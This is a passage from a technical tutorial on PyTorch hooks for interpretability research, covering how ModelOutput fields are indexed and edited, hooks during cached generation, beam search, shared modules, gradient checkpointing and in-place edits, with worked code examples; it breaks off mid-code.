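Some custom modules return a named tuple, whose items have names as well as positions. If a hook replaces it with an ordinary tuple, code that reads `output[0]` still works, but code that reads `output.hidden` raises an `AttributeError`. Calling `output._replace(hidden=new)` returns a copy of the same type with one item changed.

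### Reading fields from a ModelOutput

A program can read a ModelOutput field as an attribute, by key or by position, as in `output.logits`, `output["logits"]` and `output[0]`. Position is unreliable because indexing skips fields that are `None`. In an example from Hugging Face, a BERT classifier called with labels returns a loss followed by logits. Without labels there is no loss, so the logits move from position 1 to position 0.

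The positions shift further in a language model such as Llama, which by default also returns `past_key_values`, the cache of attention keys and values for generating text:

| Options | `[0]` | `[1]` | `[2]` | `[3]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `use_cache=False` | logits | – | – | – |
| defaults | logits | past_key_values | – | – |
| `output_hidden_states=True` | logits | past_key_values | hidden_states | – |
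| the same, with `labels` | loss | logits | past_key_values | hidden_states |

A hook that reads `output[0]` gets the logits unless the model is called with labels, in which case it gets the loss, a single number. If the hook saves the average of the values it reads, the loss will still look like a plausible result.

The parameter lists in the Hugging Face documentation aren't a reliable guide to the positions either. The list for `CausalLMOutputWithCrossAttentions`, the type GPT-2 returns, puts `past_key_values` last. The constructor signature above the list gives the actual order, with `past_key_values` third.

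A field can be `None` even when the user asked for it. Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* describes a bug in version 5 in which CLIP's text and vision models left out the hidden states and attention weights. With `output_attentions=True`, `output.attentions` was `None`, which is easy to notice. But code that read the attention weights from `output[-1]` would have received the last field that had a value, normally `pooler_output`, a summary vector for the whole input.

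The contents of a field can also differ between models. `hidden_states` is normally a tuple with one tensor per layer, but NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.training.model_output_utils* warns that some custom models store only the final tensor there to save memory. On such a model, `output.hidden_states[-1]` selects the last prompt in the batch instead of the last layer. This is the same error as with `output[0]`, and it is just as hard to notice when the batch has only one prompt.

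Unpacking is another trap:

```python
from transformers.modeling_outputs import (
    BaseModelOutputWithPast,
    CausalLMOutputWithPast,
)

result = CausalLMOutputWithPast(loss=torch.tensor(0.7),
                                logits=torch.zeros(1, 1, 2))
loss, logits = result
print(loss, logits)                # loss logits
loss, logits = result.to_tuple()
print(loss.item() > 0)             # True
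```

The first unpacking assigns the strings `"loss"` and `"logits"` to the variables because a ModelOutput is a kind of dictionary, and looping over a Python dictionary yields its keys. The method `to_tuple()` returns the values, again without the `None` fields.

### Changing fields in a ModelOutput

Unlike a tuple, a ModelOutput can change after the model has created it. PyTorch gives the hook the same object that it later returns to the caller, so assigning a new tensor to a field takes effect even if the hook returns `None`:

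```python
class Head(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return CausalLMOutputWithPast(logits=x)

def raise_logits(module, args, output):
    output["logits"] = output["logits"] + 1      # no return

head = Head()
handle = head.register_forward_hook(raise_logits)
print(head(torch.zeros(1, 1, 2)).logits)         # tensor([[[1., 1.]]])
handle.remove()
```

A hook that only measures something should not store temporary results in the output's fields. For instance, `output.logits = output.logits.softmax(-1)` would give the caller probabilities instead of logits.

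Assigning by key is slightly safer than assigning by attribute. In the 4.x source, assigning by key updates both the dictionary entry and the attribute, but assigning by attribute updates the entry only if the field is already in the dictionary and the new value isn't `None`. After `output.attentions = None`, the attribute is `None`, but `output["attentions"]` still returns the old weights.

An edit also has to come before the computation it should affect. A hook on `llama.model` that replaces `last_hidden_state` changes the logits, because `llama` computes them from that field afterwards. Replacing `hidden_states` in the same hook changes only the record the user gets back. If the caller passed labels, a hook on `llama` that changes the logits doesn't change the loss, because the model computed it from the original logits before the hook ran.

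With `return_dict=False`, the model returns a plain tuple instead of a dataclass, so the hook has to find the right item without field names and return a replacement tuple.

### A helper for all these types

The following function finds the hidden states, checks their shape, applies an edit and returns a container of the original type:

```python
def edit_hidden(output, edit, batch, width, field="last_hidden_state"):
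    if torch.is_tensor(output):
        hidden = output
    elif isinstance(output, dict):            # includes ModelOutput
        hidden = output[field]
    elif isinstance(output, tuple):
        hidden = output[0]
    else:
        raise TypeError(f"unexpected output: {type(output).__name__}")

    if not torch.is_tensor(hidden):
        raise TypeError(f"expected a tensor, got {type(hidden).__name__}")
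    shape = tuple(hidden.shape)
    if len(shape) != 3 or shape[0] != batch or shape[2] != width:
        raise ValueError(f"expected ({batch}, tokens, {width}), got {shape}")

    new = edit(hidden).to(hidden.dtype)
    if new.shape != hidden.shape:
        raise ValueError(f"the edit changed the shape to {tuple(new.shape)}")

    if torch.is_tensor(output):
        return new
    if isinstance(output, dict):
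        output[field] = new
        return output
    items = (new, *output[1:])
    if hasattr(output, "_fields"):            # a named tuple
        return type(output)(*items)
    return items
```

Here it is on four types of output, each containing the same two prompts:

```python
from collections import namedtuple
Pair = namedtuple("Pair", ["hidden", "weights"])

h = torch.zeros(2, 3, 4)
outputs = [h, (h, None), Pair(h, None),
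           BaseModelOutputWithPast(last_hidden_state=h)]

for output in outputs:
    new = edit_hidden(output, lambda t: t + vector, batch=2, width=4)
    hidden = new if torch.is_tensor(new) else new[0]
    print(type(new).__name__, hidden[:, 0, 0].tolist())
# Tensor [1.0, 1.0]
# tuple [1.0, 1.0]
# Pair [1.0, 1.0]
# BaseModelOutputWithPast [1.0, 1.0]
```

A hook should return the function's result:

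```python
def steer_safely(module, args, output):
    return edit_hidden(output, lambda t: t + vector, batch=2, width=4)
```

For a real Llama model, `width` is `llama.config.hidden_size`, and `vector` must have that length and be on the same device as the layer. `batch` is the number of sequences the model processes together, which in beam search is the number of prompts times the number of beams. The function accepts any number of tokens because that number changes during text generation.

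The first shape check stops the function when item 0 of a tuple is a loss, or when a model with hyper-connections returns several streams in a four-dimensional tensor. The second catches an edit that returns only the steering vector. Without this check, a block would broadcast the vector over every token with no obvious sign of a mistake. The function converts the result to the original `dtype` because adding a float32 vector to bfloat16 hidden states gives a float32 tensor, which a later bfloat16 layer would usually reject.

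The function always takes item 0 of a tuple, which is wrong for the vLLM version of a Llama layer. That layer returns the MLP's output first and the saved residual second, and a shape check can't distinguish them because they have the same shape.

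## Modules called more than once

PyTorch stores a hook on a module object and runs it every time the model calls that object. Text generation calls each block many times, and some models also reuse a module within a single forward pass. A hook that stores its result in one variable, as in `saved["mlp"] = output`, keeps only the output of the last call. Appending to a list keeps the output of every call, but mixes outputs from separate runs unless the code clears the list between runs.

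This recorder numbers the calls, notes each output's shape, and has a method for starting again:

```python
class CallRecorder:
    def __init__(self, module):
        self.calls = []
        self.handle = module.register_forward_hook(self.save)

    def reset(self):
        self.calls = []

    def save(self, module, args, output):
        value = first(output).detach().clone()
        self.calls.append((len(self.calls), tuple(value.shape), value))
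```

The researcher should call `reset()` before each run, whether that is one model call or a whole `generate` call. Resetting automatically from a pre-hook on the outermost model would leave only the last step's record during generation, because `generate` calls that model once per step.

### Calls during text generation

A language model generates one token at a time. The first pass, called prefill, processes the whole prompt and gives the scores for the first new token. Each later pass, called a decode step, processes only the token the model has just produced. It doesn't need to reprocess earlier tokens because attention stores their keys and values in a key-value cache. A token's key determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is the information they receive from it.

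With a 12-token prompt in `inputs`, five new tokens and a Llama model of width 4,096, the recorder gives:

```python
recorder = CallRecorder(llama.model.layers[5])
llama.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=5, min_new_tokens=5,
               do_sample=False)
for index, shape, value in recorder.calls:
    print(index, shape)
recorder.handle.remove()
# 0 (1, 12, 4096)
# 1 (1, 1, 4096)
# 2 (1, 1, 4096)
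# 3 (1, 1, 4096)
# 4 (1, 1, 4096)
```

The block runs five times, first on the 12 prompt tokens and then on each of the first four new tokens. This covers 16 positions, although the finished text has 17 tokens. Generation stops as soon as the model has chosen the fifth new token, so that token never goes through the blocks. To get its activations, the researcher has to run the model once more on the full text. A hook that overwrites a single variable on each call would end up with only the vector for the fourth new token.

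The generation loop in Hugging Face's *Caching* shows the same pattern. Its first pass receives the tokenized prompt, and every later pass receives only `next_token_ids`. Without the cache, the model reprocesses the entire sequence for every new token, as Oakland University's *KV-Cache* explains. There are still five calls, but they process 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 tokens, so joining the saved tensors would give 70 positions, most of them repeats.

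There can also be fewer than five hook calls. *How the KV Cache Works in HuggingFace Transformers* (jifengwu2k, 2026) describes a `StaticCache` that reserves its memory in advance so that PyTorch can compile the decode steps or capture them in a CUDA graph. The recorder would miss any steps that PyTorch replays from a CUDA graph.

### Which tokens an edit reaches

An index into the output counts from the start of the current call, not from the start of the text. In a decode step the tensor has only one position, which is index 0 and index −1 at once. The table shows what an edit changes in the example, with positions counted from zero:

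| Part of the output | Prefill | Each decode step | Positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[:, 5:6]` | position 5 | nothing | 5 |
| `[:, 5]` | position 5 | raises an `IndexError` | 5, then generation fails |
| `[:, 0]` | position 0 | the new token | 0 and 12–15 |
| `[:, -1]` | position 11 | the new token | 11–15 |
| `[:, :]` | positions 0–11 | the new token | 0–15 |

An edit at position 5 therefore affects only the prefill, while an edit at position −1 affects every call. The third row is the easiest to get wrong, because a researcher who wants to change only the first token of the prompt will also change every new token that goes through the block, and PyTorch won't raise an error.

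Many hooks avoid the `IndexError` by checking that the tensor has more than one position. That check identifies the prefill here but not in every case. A one-token prompt has a prefill of length 1, and some serving systems split a long prompt into several calls. In a chat that reuses the cache from the previous turn, index 5 is the sixth token not yet in the cache, not the sixth token of the conversation.

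Models keep track of the absolute position separately. In the Qwen3 code that jifengwu2k quotes, the model counts the tokens already in the cache and adds that number to the index within the call. For the example, `position_ids` contains 0 to 11 in the prefill and then 12, 13, 14 and 15. Llama layers in transformers 5 receive this tensor as a keyword argument, so a hook can use it:

```python
def add_at_position_5(module, args, kwargs, output):
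    here = kwargs["position_ids"] == 5
    return torch.where(here[..., None], output + vector, output)

handle = llama.model.layers[5].register_forward_hook(
    add_at_position_5, with_kwargs=True)
```

Here `vector` must match the model's width, device and `dtype`. The hook also helps when a batch contains prompts of different lengths. Generation normally needs left padding, so index 5 falls on different tokens in different rows, but `generate` numbers positions from each prompt's first real token.

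### Edits that stay in the cache

An edit made during prefill can keep affecting the text after the researcher removes the hook. Hugging Face notes that a token's representation doesn't change once the model has processed it, which is why the model can reuse its keys and values. If a hook changed the residual stream before a block computed its keys and values, the cache holds the altered keys and values, and every decode step reads them.

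A version of the example block with a cache shows the effect. Its attention adds up all the inputs so far and multiplies the sum by 0.5:

```python
class CachedAttention(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.cache = None

    def forward(self, x):
        past = x[:, :0] if self.cache is None else self.cache
        self.cache = torch.cat([past, x], dim=1)
        return 0.5 * self.cache.cumsum(1)[:, -x.shape[1]:]

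class CachedBlock(Block):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.attn = CachedAttention()

for amount in (0.0, 2.0):
    cached = CachedBlock()
    change = torch.tensor([[[amount], [0.0]]])
    handle = cached.register_forward_pre_hook(
        lambda module, args: args[0] + change)
    cached(torch.full((1, 2, 1), 4.0))                 # prefill
    handle.remove()
    print(cached(torch.full((1, 1, 1), 4.0)).item())   # decode step
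# 30.0
# 33.0
```

All three tokens have the value 4, so their sum is 12. Without an edit, attention returns 0.5 × 12 = 6 in the decode step, the mid-block stream is 4 + 6 = 10, and the block returns 30. Adding 2 to the first token during prefill raises the sum to 14 and the block's output in the decode step to 33, even though no hook is present in that step.

Editing the input of `layers[i]` changes the keys and values that block `i` stores, and usually those of later blocks too. Editing the output of `layers[i]` changes only later blocks' keys and values, because block `i` has already stored its own. No blocks follow the last one, so editing its output at position 5 has no effect on the generated text, although editing it at the last position can still change which token the model picks next.

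Turning the cache off with `use_cache=False` can change an experiment's result as well as its speed. With a cache, the edit that the `[:, -1]` hook makes at position 11 remains in the stored keys and values while the hook goes on to edit positions 12 to 15. Without a cache, the second call recomputes position 11 unedited and edits only position 12, so each call contains a single edited position. The edit at `[:, 5:6]` doesn't have this problem as long as the hook stays on, because every uncached call includes position 5 and the hook edits it again.

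The same mechanism can contaminate a baseline. If a researcher saves time by reusing an edited run's cache in an unedited run, both runs use the edited prompt, so the baseline needs a cache filled without the hook.

### Beam search and assisted decoding

Beam search develops several candidate texts at once. With four beams, the example still takes five calls if the search runs for all five tokens, but each call has four rows per prompt. After each step, the search keeps the best candidates and may reorder them. Row 2 in one call may continue row 0 of the previous call, so joining the recorded rows by number can mix activations from different texts. The `beam_indices` field that `generate` can return shows which row each token of the final text came from. Some recorded activations belong to candidates that the search later dropped.

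Assisted decoding reduces the number of calls. According to Hugging Face's *Assisted decoding*, a helper proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one forward pass. Suppose the helper proposes four tokens after the 12-token prompt, and the main model processes all 16 together. If it accepts all four, the same pass also produces a fifth new token, so the block runs once, with length 16, instead of the five times needed in ordinary generation. An edit at `[:, -1]` would then change only position 15, while in ordinary generation it would change positions 11 to 15.

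If the main model rejects the second proposal, the recorder still has activations for it and for the two after it. A later call processes those positions again with different tokens, so the record contains some positions twice. Prompt lookup copies likely continuations from the prompt instead of using a helper model, so its call lengths also depend on whether the text repeats.

Hooks on the main model don't fire while a separate helper model drafts, because the helper has its own modules. Self-speculative decoding drafts with the main model's early layers. With `assistant_early_exit=4`, hooks on the first four layers fire during both drafting and checking, and hooks on later layers fire only during checking. As a result, two layers of the same model can have different call counts in one run.

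For most interpretability experiments, greedy decoding or ordinary sampling with one beam is easier to interpret. If the text already exists, a single forward pass over all of it runs each block once, so index 5 is position 5 (assuming no padding).

### One module in several places

Some models use the same block at several depths to save parameters. The base version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, has 12 layers but only one layer module, which it calls 12 times. Looped transformers run a block or a stack of blocks repeatedly. If a looped model runs its stack four times per pass, the five passes of the generation example call each block 20 times.

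The two-block model from earlier becomes a looped model when both places contain the same object:

```python
x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])
shared = Block()
looped = TinyModel(shared, shared)

def names_of(module, **options):
    return [name for name, m in looped.named_modules(**options)
            if m is module]

print(names_of(shared))                           # ['layers.0']
print(names_of(shared, remove_duplicate=False))   # ['layers.0', 'layers.1']

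recorder = CallRecorder(shared)
looped(x)
print([value.item() for _, _, value in recorder.calls])   # [18.0, 81.0]
recorder.handle.remove()
```

By default, `named_modules()` lists a repeated object only once. In an example in PyTorch's source code for the method, a `Sequential` contains the same linear layer twice, and the method lists the layer only under the name `0`. A script that stores one output per name would have an entry for `layers.0` but none for `layers.1`. The entry for `layers.0` would be 81, from the second call, although a reader would expect 18 from the name.

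Passing `remove_duplicate=False` lists the second name but doesn't separate the calls. Hooking both names puts two hooks on one object, and each fires on both calls, so a dictionary keyed by name ends up with 81 under both names. The option also doesn't show loops inside a `forward` method. ALBERT's layer module has one name however many times the model calls it, so counting the calls is the reliable check.

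An edit on a shared block applies to every use unless the hook counts too:

```python
def edit_call(target):
    index = -1

    def hook(module, args, output):
        nonlocal index
        index += 1
        if index == target:
            return output + 1

    return hook

for target in (0, 1):
    handle = shared.register_forward_hook(edit_call(target))
    print(looped(x).item())
    handle.remove()
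# 85.5
# 82.0
```

Adding 1 after the first use changes 18 to 19, and the second use turns that into 85.5. Adding 1 only after the second use gives 82. A hook without the counter would add 1 after both uses and give 86.5. The counter starts at zero when the researcher creates the hook, so each run needs a new hook.

Small modules without parameters are also easy to reuse. In PyTorch's introduction to modules, the example network `DynamicNet` runs three linear layers in a loop and applies the same activation module after each one. If the caller chooses `relu`, a hook on that module fires three times in one pass, and a hook on the other activation, `lrelu`, never fires. Averaging the ReLU's outputs over all calls would combine activations from three depths of the network.

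### Experts that receive only some tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model with separate expert modules, the number of tokens an expert receives and the number of calls to it both depend on the text. This example has two experts and picks one per token:

```python
class RoutedExperts(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.experts = nn.ModuleList([Scale(2.0), Scale(3.0)])

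    def forward(self, x, chosen):
        out = torch.zeros_like(x)
        for i, expert in enumerate(self.experts):
            rows = chosen == i
            if rows.any():
                out[rows] = expert(x[rows])
        return out

routed = RoutedExperts()
recorder = CallRecorder(routed.experts[1])
for choice in ([0, 1, 1], [0], [1]):      # prefill, then two decode steps
    chosen = torch.tensor([choice])
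    routed(torch.full((1, len(choice), 1), 6.0), chosen)
print([(index, shape) for index, shape, _ in recorder.calls])
# [(0, (2, 1)), (1, (1, 1))]
recorder.handle.remove()
```

The second expert receives two of the three prompt tokens, nothing in the first decode step and one token in the second. Its second call, call 1, therefore belongs to the model's third pass. To match each call to its pass, a pre-hook on the outermost model can add 1 to a shared counter, and the expert's hook can store that number with each call.

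The expert's output also has no batch or sequence dimension, since the parent selects individual tokens. An edit at `[-1]` would change whichever token is last in the expert's list. In the Mixtral code from transformers 4.36, tokens for which the expert was the router's first choice come before those for which it was the second, so the rows aren't in text order. Matching rows to tokens requires the router's choices from the same forward pass and the parent's sorting rule.

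Some implementations call every expert and pass an empty tensor to those without tokens. The hook still fires for those experts, but the mean of an empty output is NaN (not a number), which would make a running average NaN as well.

### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding most intermediate values after the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025) describes this as rerunning a segment of the forward pass. Forward hooks inside that segment can therefore fire again during the backward pass, when the researcher may not expect them to.

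PyTorch has two versions of the method. The older one, `use_reentrant=True`, always reruns the whole segment. The recommended one, `use_reentrant=False`, stops by default as soon as it has the values it needs, so some hooks may fire twice and others once. The example block needs trainable factors to show this, because with fixed factors there is nothing to recompute:

```python
from torch.utils.checkpoint import checkpoint, set_checkpoint_early_stop

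learned = Block()
learned.attn = Scale(nn.Parameter(torch.tensor(0.5)))
learned.mlp = Scale(nn.Parameter(torch.tensor(2.0)))

fired = []
handles = [
    learned.attn.register_forward_hook(lambda *a: fired.append("attn")),
    learned.mlp.register_forward_hook(lambda *a: fired.append("mlp")),
]
for early_stop in (False, True):
    fired.clear()
    with set_checkpoint_early_stop(early_stop):
        out = checkpoint(learned, x, use_reentrant=False)
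    out.sum().backward()
    print(fired)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
# ['attn', 'mlp', 'attn', 'mlp']
# ['attn', 'mlp', 'attn']
```

In the second case, PyTorch stops partway through the MLP's `forward` method, once it has everything it needs and before the MLP's forward hook runs. It stops by raising an exception internally, so a hook registered with `always_call=True` would still run and receive `None`.

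Duplicate records are fairly easy to spot. An edit that differs between the two runs is worse, because it can produce wrong gradients. The call-counting hook from the looped model does this:

```python
learned.zero_grad()
handle = learned.attn.register_forward_hook(edit_call(0))
out = checkpoint(learned, x, use_reentrant=False)
out.sum().backward()
handle.remove()
print(out.item(), learned.mlp.factor.grad.item())   # 21.0 6.0
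```

In the forward pass, the hook raises the mid-block stream from 6 to 7, and the block returns 21. The gradient for the MLP's factor equals the MLP's input, so it should be 7. By the rerun, the counter has advanced and the hook no longer edits the stream, so PyTorch recomputes the input as 6 and computes a gradient of 6. The output therefore comes from the edited model, while the gradient mixes values from the edited and unedited models.

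PyTorch warns that if a rerun differs from the original run, for example because of a global variable, the gradients can be wrong without raising an error. Its default check compares only the shapes, data types and devices of the recomputed tensors, which all match here.

Random edits are safer than counters if they use PyTorch's default random number generators. By default, PyTorch restores the state of these generators for the rerun, so `torch.randn_like(output)` normally gives the same noise both times. Restoring the state works for the CPU and one other type of device, and `preserve_rng_state=False` turns it off. PyTorch doesn't restore the state of Python's `random` module or NumPy's generator, so noise from either will differ in the rerun.

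If an editing hook is removed between the forward and backward passes, the rerun happens without the edit, which causes the same error as the counter. With checkpointing on, an editing hook has to stay in place until the backward pass finishes. A hook that only records values can be removed before the backward pass, which also prevents the duplicates.

If memory allows, turning checkpointing off with `model.gradient_checkpointing_disable()` is simpler. Models in transformers use checkpointing only in training mode, so `model.eval()` also turns it off. Gradients can still be computed in evaluation mode, but dropout is off too.

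## In-place edits and shared memory

The recording hooks so far copy each tensor with `clone()` before storing it. Without the copy, a saved activation can change after the hook finishes, because PyTorch tensors can share memory. An in-place edit overwrites that memory instead of making a new tensor, so the values change for every variable that refers to it.

### Which operations share memory

A second variable or view that refers to the same memory is an alias. Plain assignment creates one, and so do `detach()` and most slices:

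```python
t = torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0, 3.0])
same = t               # another name for the same tensor
detached = t.detach()  # new tensor, same memory
part = t[:2]           # slice, same memory
picked = t[[0, 1]]     # list of indices, new memory
copy = t.clone()       # new memory

t.add_(10)             # in-place edit
for value in (same, detached, part, picked, copy):
    print(value.tolist())
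# [11.0, 12.0, 13.0]
# [11.0, 12.0, 13.0]
# [11.0, 12.0]
# [1.0, 2.0]
# [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]
```

`part` and `picked` differ because basic indexing, with numbers and slices, returns a view of the original tensor, while advanced indexing, with lists or masks, returns a copy (PyTorch, *Tensor Views*, 2026). Assigning to an index edits the original in place in both cases. A hook that runs `output[mask] = 0` therefore changes `output`, but `output[mask].zero_()` zeroes a temporary copy and leaves `output` unchanged.

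Some operations copy a tensor only when they need to. `reshape` and `flatten` can return either a view or a new tensor, and `contiguous()` returns the tensor itself if its memory is already in order. `cpu()` copies a tensor from a GPU but returns the same tensor if it is already on the CPU, and `float()` copies a bfloat16 tensor but not a float32 one. A hook that saves `output.detach().cpu()` may therefore work correctly when the model runs on a GPU but save aliases when it runs on a CPU.

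In-place edits are fairly easy to recognise in code. They use a method whose name ends in an underscore, such as `add_`, an operator such as `+=`, or assignment to an index. By contrast, `output = output + 1` creates a new tensor and assigns it to the local variable `output`. If a hook does this and returns nothing, the model continues with the original tensor.

### Hooks that edit in place

A hook can change the model without returning anything. When a pre-hook on the example block's second norm returned a new tensor with 1 added, the block gave 20 instead of the intended 21. Here is the same edit in place:

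```python
def add_in_place(module, args):
    args[0].add_(1)               # returns nothing

x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])
print(run_with(block.norm2.register_forward_pre_hook, add_in_place))  # 21.0
```

The norm's argument and the block's variable `mid` are the same tensor, so the edit changes both from 6 to 7.

This also works on a Llama layer in transformers, which saves the stream under a second name just before the second norm, but only because both names refer to the same tensor. If a later release copied the stream first, the edit would reach only the MLP, and the result would go back to the equivalent of 20 without an error. Editing attention's output doesn't depend on this shared tensor.

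The shared tensor may also belong to the caller. A pre-hook on the whole block edits the tensor that the researcher passed in:

```python
handle = block.register_forward_pre_hook(add_in_place)
print(block(x).item(), block(x).item())   # 22.5 27.0
handle.remove()
print(x.item())                           # 6.0
x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])               # restore the input
```

The second call starts from 5 instead of 4, and `x` keeps its new value after the hook is removed. If the researcher ran the unedited model as a baseline, it would return 27 instead of 18. A language model that receives token IDs avoids this problem because it looks up new embeddings on each call. The problem appears when the researcher passes embeddings directly or runs a single block on saved activations.

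#### Editing the input after `forward` has run

As PyTorch's version 2.1 reference page for the global version of the hook notes, a forward hook's in-place edit of the input "will not have effect on forward". That is true of the module's own `forward` method, but the parent may still be using the same tensor:

```python
def edit_input_late(module, args, output):
    args[0].add_(1)

copying = Block()
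copying.norm2 = Scale(1.0)       # returns a new tensor, like a real norm
handle = copying.norm2.register_forward_hook(edit_input_late)
print(copying(x).item())         # 19.0
handle.remove()
```

The norm has already returned 6, so the MLP still returns 12. The block then adds 12 to `mid`, which is now 7, and gets 19. With the original identity norm, the result would be 21, because `nn.Identity` returns its input and the late edit therefore also changes the norm's output. Dropout modules in evaluation mode also return their input, so editing a dropout module's output in place can change its input too.

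PyTorch's newer page for the same function leaves the sentence out and tells users to change the output by returning a new value.

In-place edits are common in older hook code because there was once no alternative. The forum thread *Modify output forward hooks* quotes source code in which PyTorch raised a `RuntimeError` if a forward hook returned a value. Another thread, *Why not modify forward hook output?*, quotes an instruction in the documentation that the hook should not modify the input or output.

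### Models that overwrite a tensor after the hook

The reverse can also happen: the hook leaves the tensor alone, and the model edits it later. This version of the example block saves memory by adding the residual in place:

```python
class InPlaceBlock(Block):
    def forward(self, x):
        residual = x
        hidden = self.attn(self.norm1(x))
        hidden += residual
        residual = hidden
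        hidden = self.mlp(self.norm2(hidden))
        hidden += residual
        return hidden

inplace = InPlaceBlock()
refs, copies = {}, {}

def save_both(name):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        refs[name] = output.detach()
        copies[name] = output.detach().clone()
    return hook

handles = [inplace.attn.register_forward_hook(save_both("attn")),
           inplace.mlp.register_forward_hook(save_both("mlp"))]
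print(inplace(x).item())                           # 18.0
print({k: v.item() for k, v in refs.items()})      # {'attn': 6.0, 'mlp': 18.0}
print({k: v.item() for k, v in copies.items()})    # {'attn': 2.0, 'mlp': 12.0}
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

Both hooks run at the right time. Attention returns 2, and `hidden += residual` then changes it to 6 in the same memory without triggering the `attn` hook again. After the pass, the reference labelled "attn" points to the mid-block stream, and the one labelled "mlp" points to the block's output.

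Printing the value inside the hook would show the correct 2, which makes the mistake harder to find. A researcher who trained a probe on these references would be studying the residual stream while believing the results were about the MLP. The additive test would catch the error if it used the uncloned values, since 4 + 6 is not 6.

Activation modules created with `inplace=True` have the same effect. If `nn.ReLU(inplace=True)` follows a linear layer, a saved reference to the linear layer's output will contain no negative numbers by the end of the pass. A pre-hook on `layers[6]` that edits its input in place also changes the tensor an earlier hook saved by reference from the output of `layers[5]`, because the model passes the same tensor from one layer to the other.

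Activation patching carries a further risk, because a hook that returns a saved tensor gives the model access to the researcher's copy:

```python
clean = torch.tensor([[[10.0]]])       # saved from another run
handle = inplace.mlp.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: clean)
print(inplace(x).item(), inplace(x).item())   # 16.0 22.0
print(clean.item())                           # 22.0
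handle.remove()
```

The first result is right because the mid-block stream is 6, and 6 + 10 = 16. But the block stored that sum in `clean`, so the second run adds 6 to 16 instead of 10. In an experiment that patches the same activation into a hundred prompts, only the first prompt would get the intended value. Returning `clean.clone()` fixes this.

### Version counters and `.data`

In-place edits cause a different problem when PyTorch computes gradients. During the forward pass, PyTorch's gradient system, autograd, builds a graph with one node per operation, and some nodes save tensors that the backward pass will need. If a program computes `a * t`, for example, the gradient with respect to `t` is `a`, so autograd saves `a`. Overwriting `a` before the backward pass would make the gradient wrong.

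To detect this, autograd gives each tensor a version counter that increases by one with each in-place edit. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that a node stores the counter's value when it saves a tensor, then checks it against the current value when the backward pass needs the tensor. If the counter has increased, PyTorch raises an error. In the forum thread *In-place operations, clone and slicing?*, the user multiplies `a`, which is 2, by `t`, and then sets `a[0] = 99`. The backward pass fails with the message that the tensor "is at version 1; expected version 0 instead".

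Aliases made with `detach()` share the original's counter. The older attribute `.data` also returns an alias outside the graph, but edits made through it don't advance the original's counter. The block with trainable factors, `learned`, shows the consequence. Its MLP computes `factor * mid`, so autograd saves `mid`, and a forward hook then adds 1 to `mid` in three different ways:

```python
edits = {
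    "directly":   lambda t: t.add_(1),
    "via detach": lambda t: t.detach().add_(1),
    "via .data":  lambda t: t.data.add_(1),
}

for name, edit in edits.items():
    def hook(module, args, output):
        edit(args[0])                  # no return

    learned.zero_grad()
    handle = learned.mlp.register_forward_hook(hook)
    out = learned(x)
    handle.remove()
    try:
        out.sum().backward()
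        print(name, learned.mlp.factor.grad.item())
    except RuntimeError:
        print(name, "error")
# directly error
# via detach error
# via .data 7.0
```

All three forward passes return 19. The MLP ran on 6, so the correct gradient for its factor is 6. With `.data`, autograd reads the overwritten memory and returns 7. PyTorch's 0.4.0 migration guide warned about this and recommended `detach()` instead.

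An in-place edit is safe if it comes before the operation that saves the tensor. The pre-hook on `norm2` that adds 1 in place gives a correct gradient of 7 for the MLP's factor, because the MLP runs on 7. Edits are also safe if no operation needs the old values. Addition doesn't save its inputs, but `exp` and ReLU save their results, so a forward hook that edits a ReLU's output in place causes an error in the backward pass.

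Whether an in-place edit causes an error can depend on the model's precision. Llama's norm in transformers first converts its input to float32. In a bfloat16 model, the conversion makes a copy, which autograd saves. A float32 model needs no conversion, so autograd saves the residual stream tensor itself. A forward hook that edits the norm's input in place could therefore cause an error in float32 but not in bfloat16.

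#### Errors without a wrong gradient

The check applies to the whole tensor, even if an edit touches only values that the backward pass doesn't need. A user in *Disable in-place correctness version check / any other workaround* had this problem with a loop that fills one tensor piece by piece, and a reply calls it "an annoying limit of the inplace detection".

The error in *.data works, .clone().detach() works; but .detach() fails. Why?* looks like another false alarm. A decoder writes each predicted token into a buffer, `out`, and at step `t` passes `out[:t].detach()` to an embedding layer, where autograd saves those token numbers. The next assignment, `out[t] = decoded`, doesn't change them, but it advances the version counter that the buffer shares with its slices, which triggers the error. Using `.data` silences the error and probably gives the right gradients in this loop, but it would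 also silence the error if a later code change made the gradients wrong. `.clone().detach()` solves the problem properly because the saved tensor has its own memory.

#### Wrong gradients without an error

According to PyTorch, a user who edits in place and sees no error can be sure that the gradients are correct. For hooks, this holds only if autograd also records the edit. Suppose a hook doubles attention's output:

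```python
def double_recorded(module, args, output):
    output.mul_(2)

def double_unrecorded(module, args, output):
    output.detach().mul_(2)

for hook in (double_recorded, double_unrecorded):
    learned.zero_grad()
    handle = learned.attn.register_forward_hook(hook)
    out = learned(x)
    handle.remove()
    out.sum().backward()
    print(out.item(), learned.attn.factor.grad.item())
# 24.0 24.0
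# 24.0 12.0
```

Both versions raise attention's output from 2 to 4, and the block returns 24. The second version edits a detached alias, so autograd doesn't record the doubling and computes half the correct gradient. The edit increments the version counter, but no node saved attention's output, so autograd never checks the counter. An in-place edit inside `torch.no_grad()` has the same effect.

Custom GPU code can also bypass the version counter. PyTorch's own operations update it automatically, but a kernel that writes directly to a tensor's memory address doesn't. Such code can call `torch.autograd.graph.increment_version` to report the edit. Tensors created under `torch.inference_mode()` have no version counter.

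### A tensor hook that stops firing

Besides hooks on modules, PyTorch has hooks on individual tensors. `output.register_hook(f)` makes PyTorch call `f` with that tensor's gradient during the backward pass. Researchers sometimes register a tensor hook inside a forward hook to get the gradient at a module's output. Editing the output in place afterwards can stop the tensor hook from firing.

The thread *Unexpected hook behavior with 3D tensor and inplace operation* describes such a case. This is a shortened version, with the call to `backward()` that the posted code leaves out:

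```python
linear = nn.Linear(4, 4)
for shape in [(4, 4), (4, 4, 4)]:
    inp = torch.randn(shape)
    out = linear(inp)
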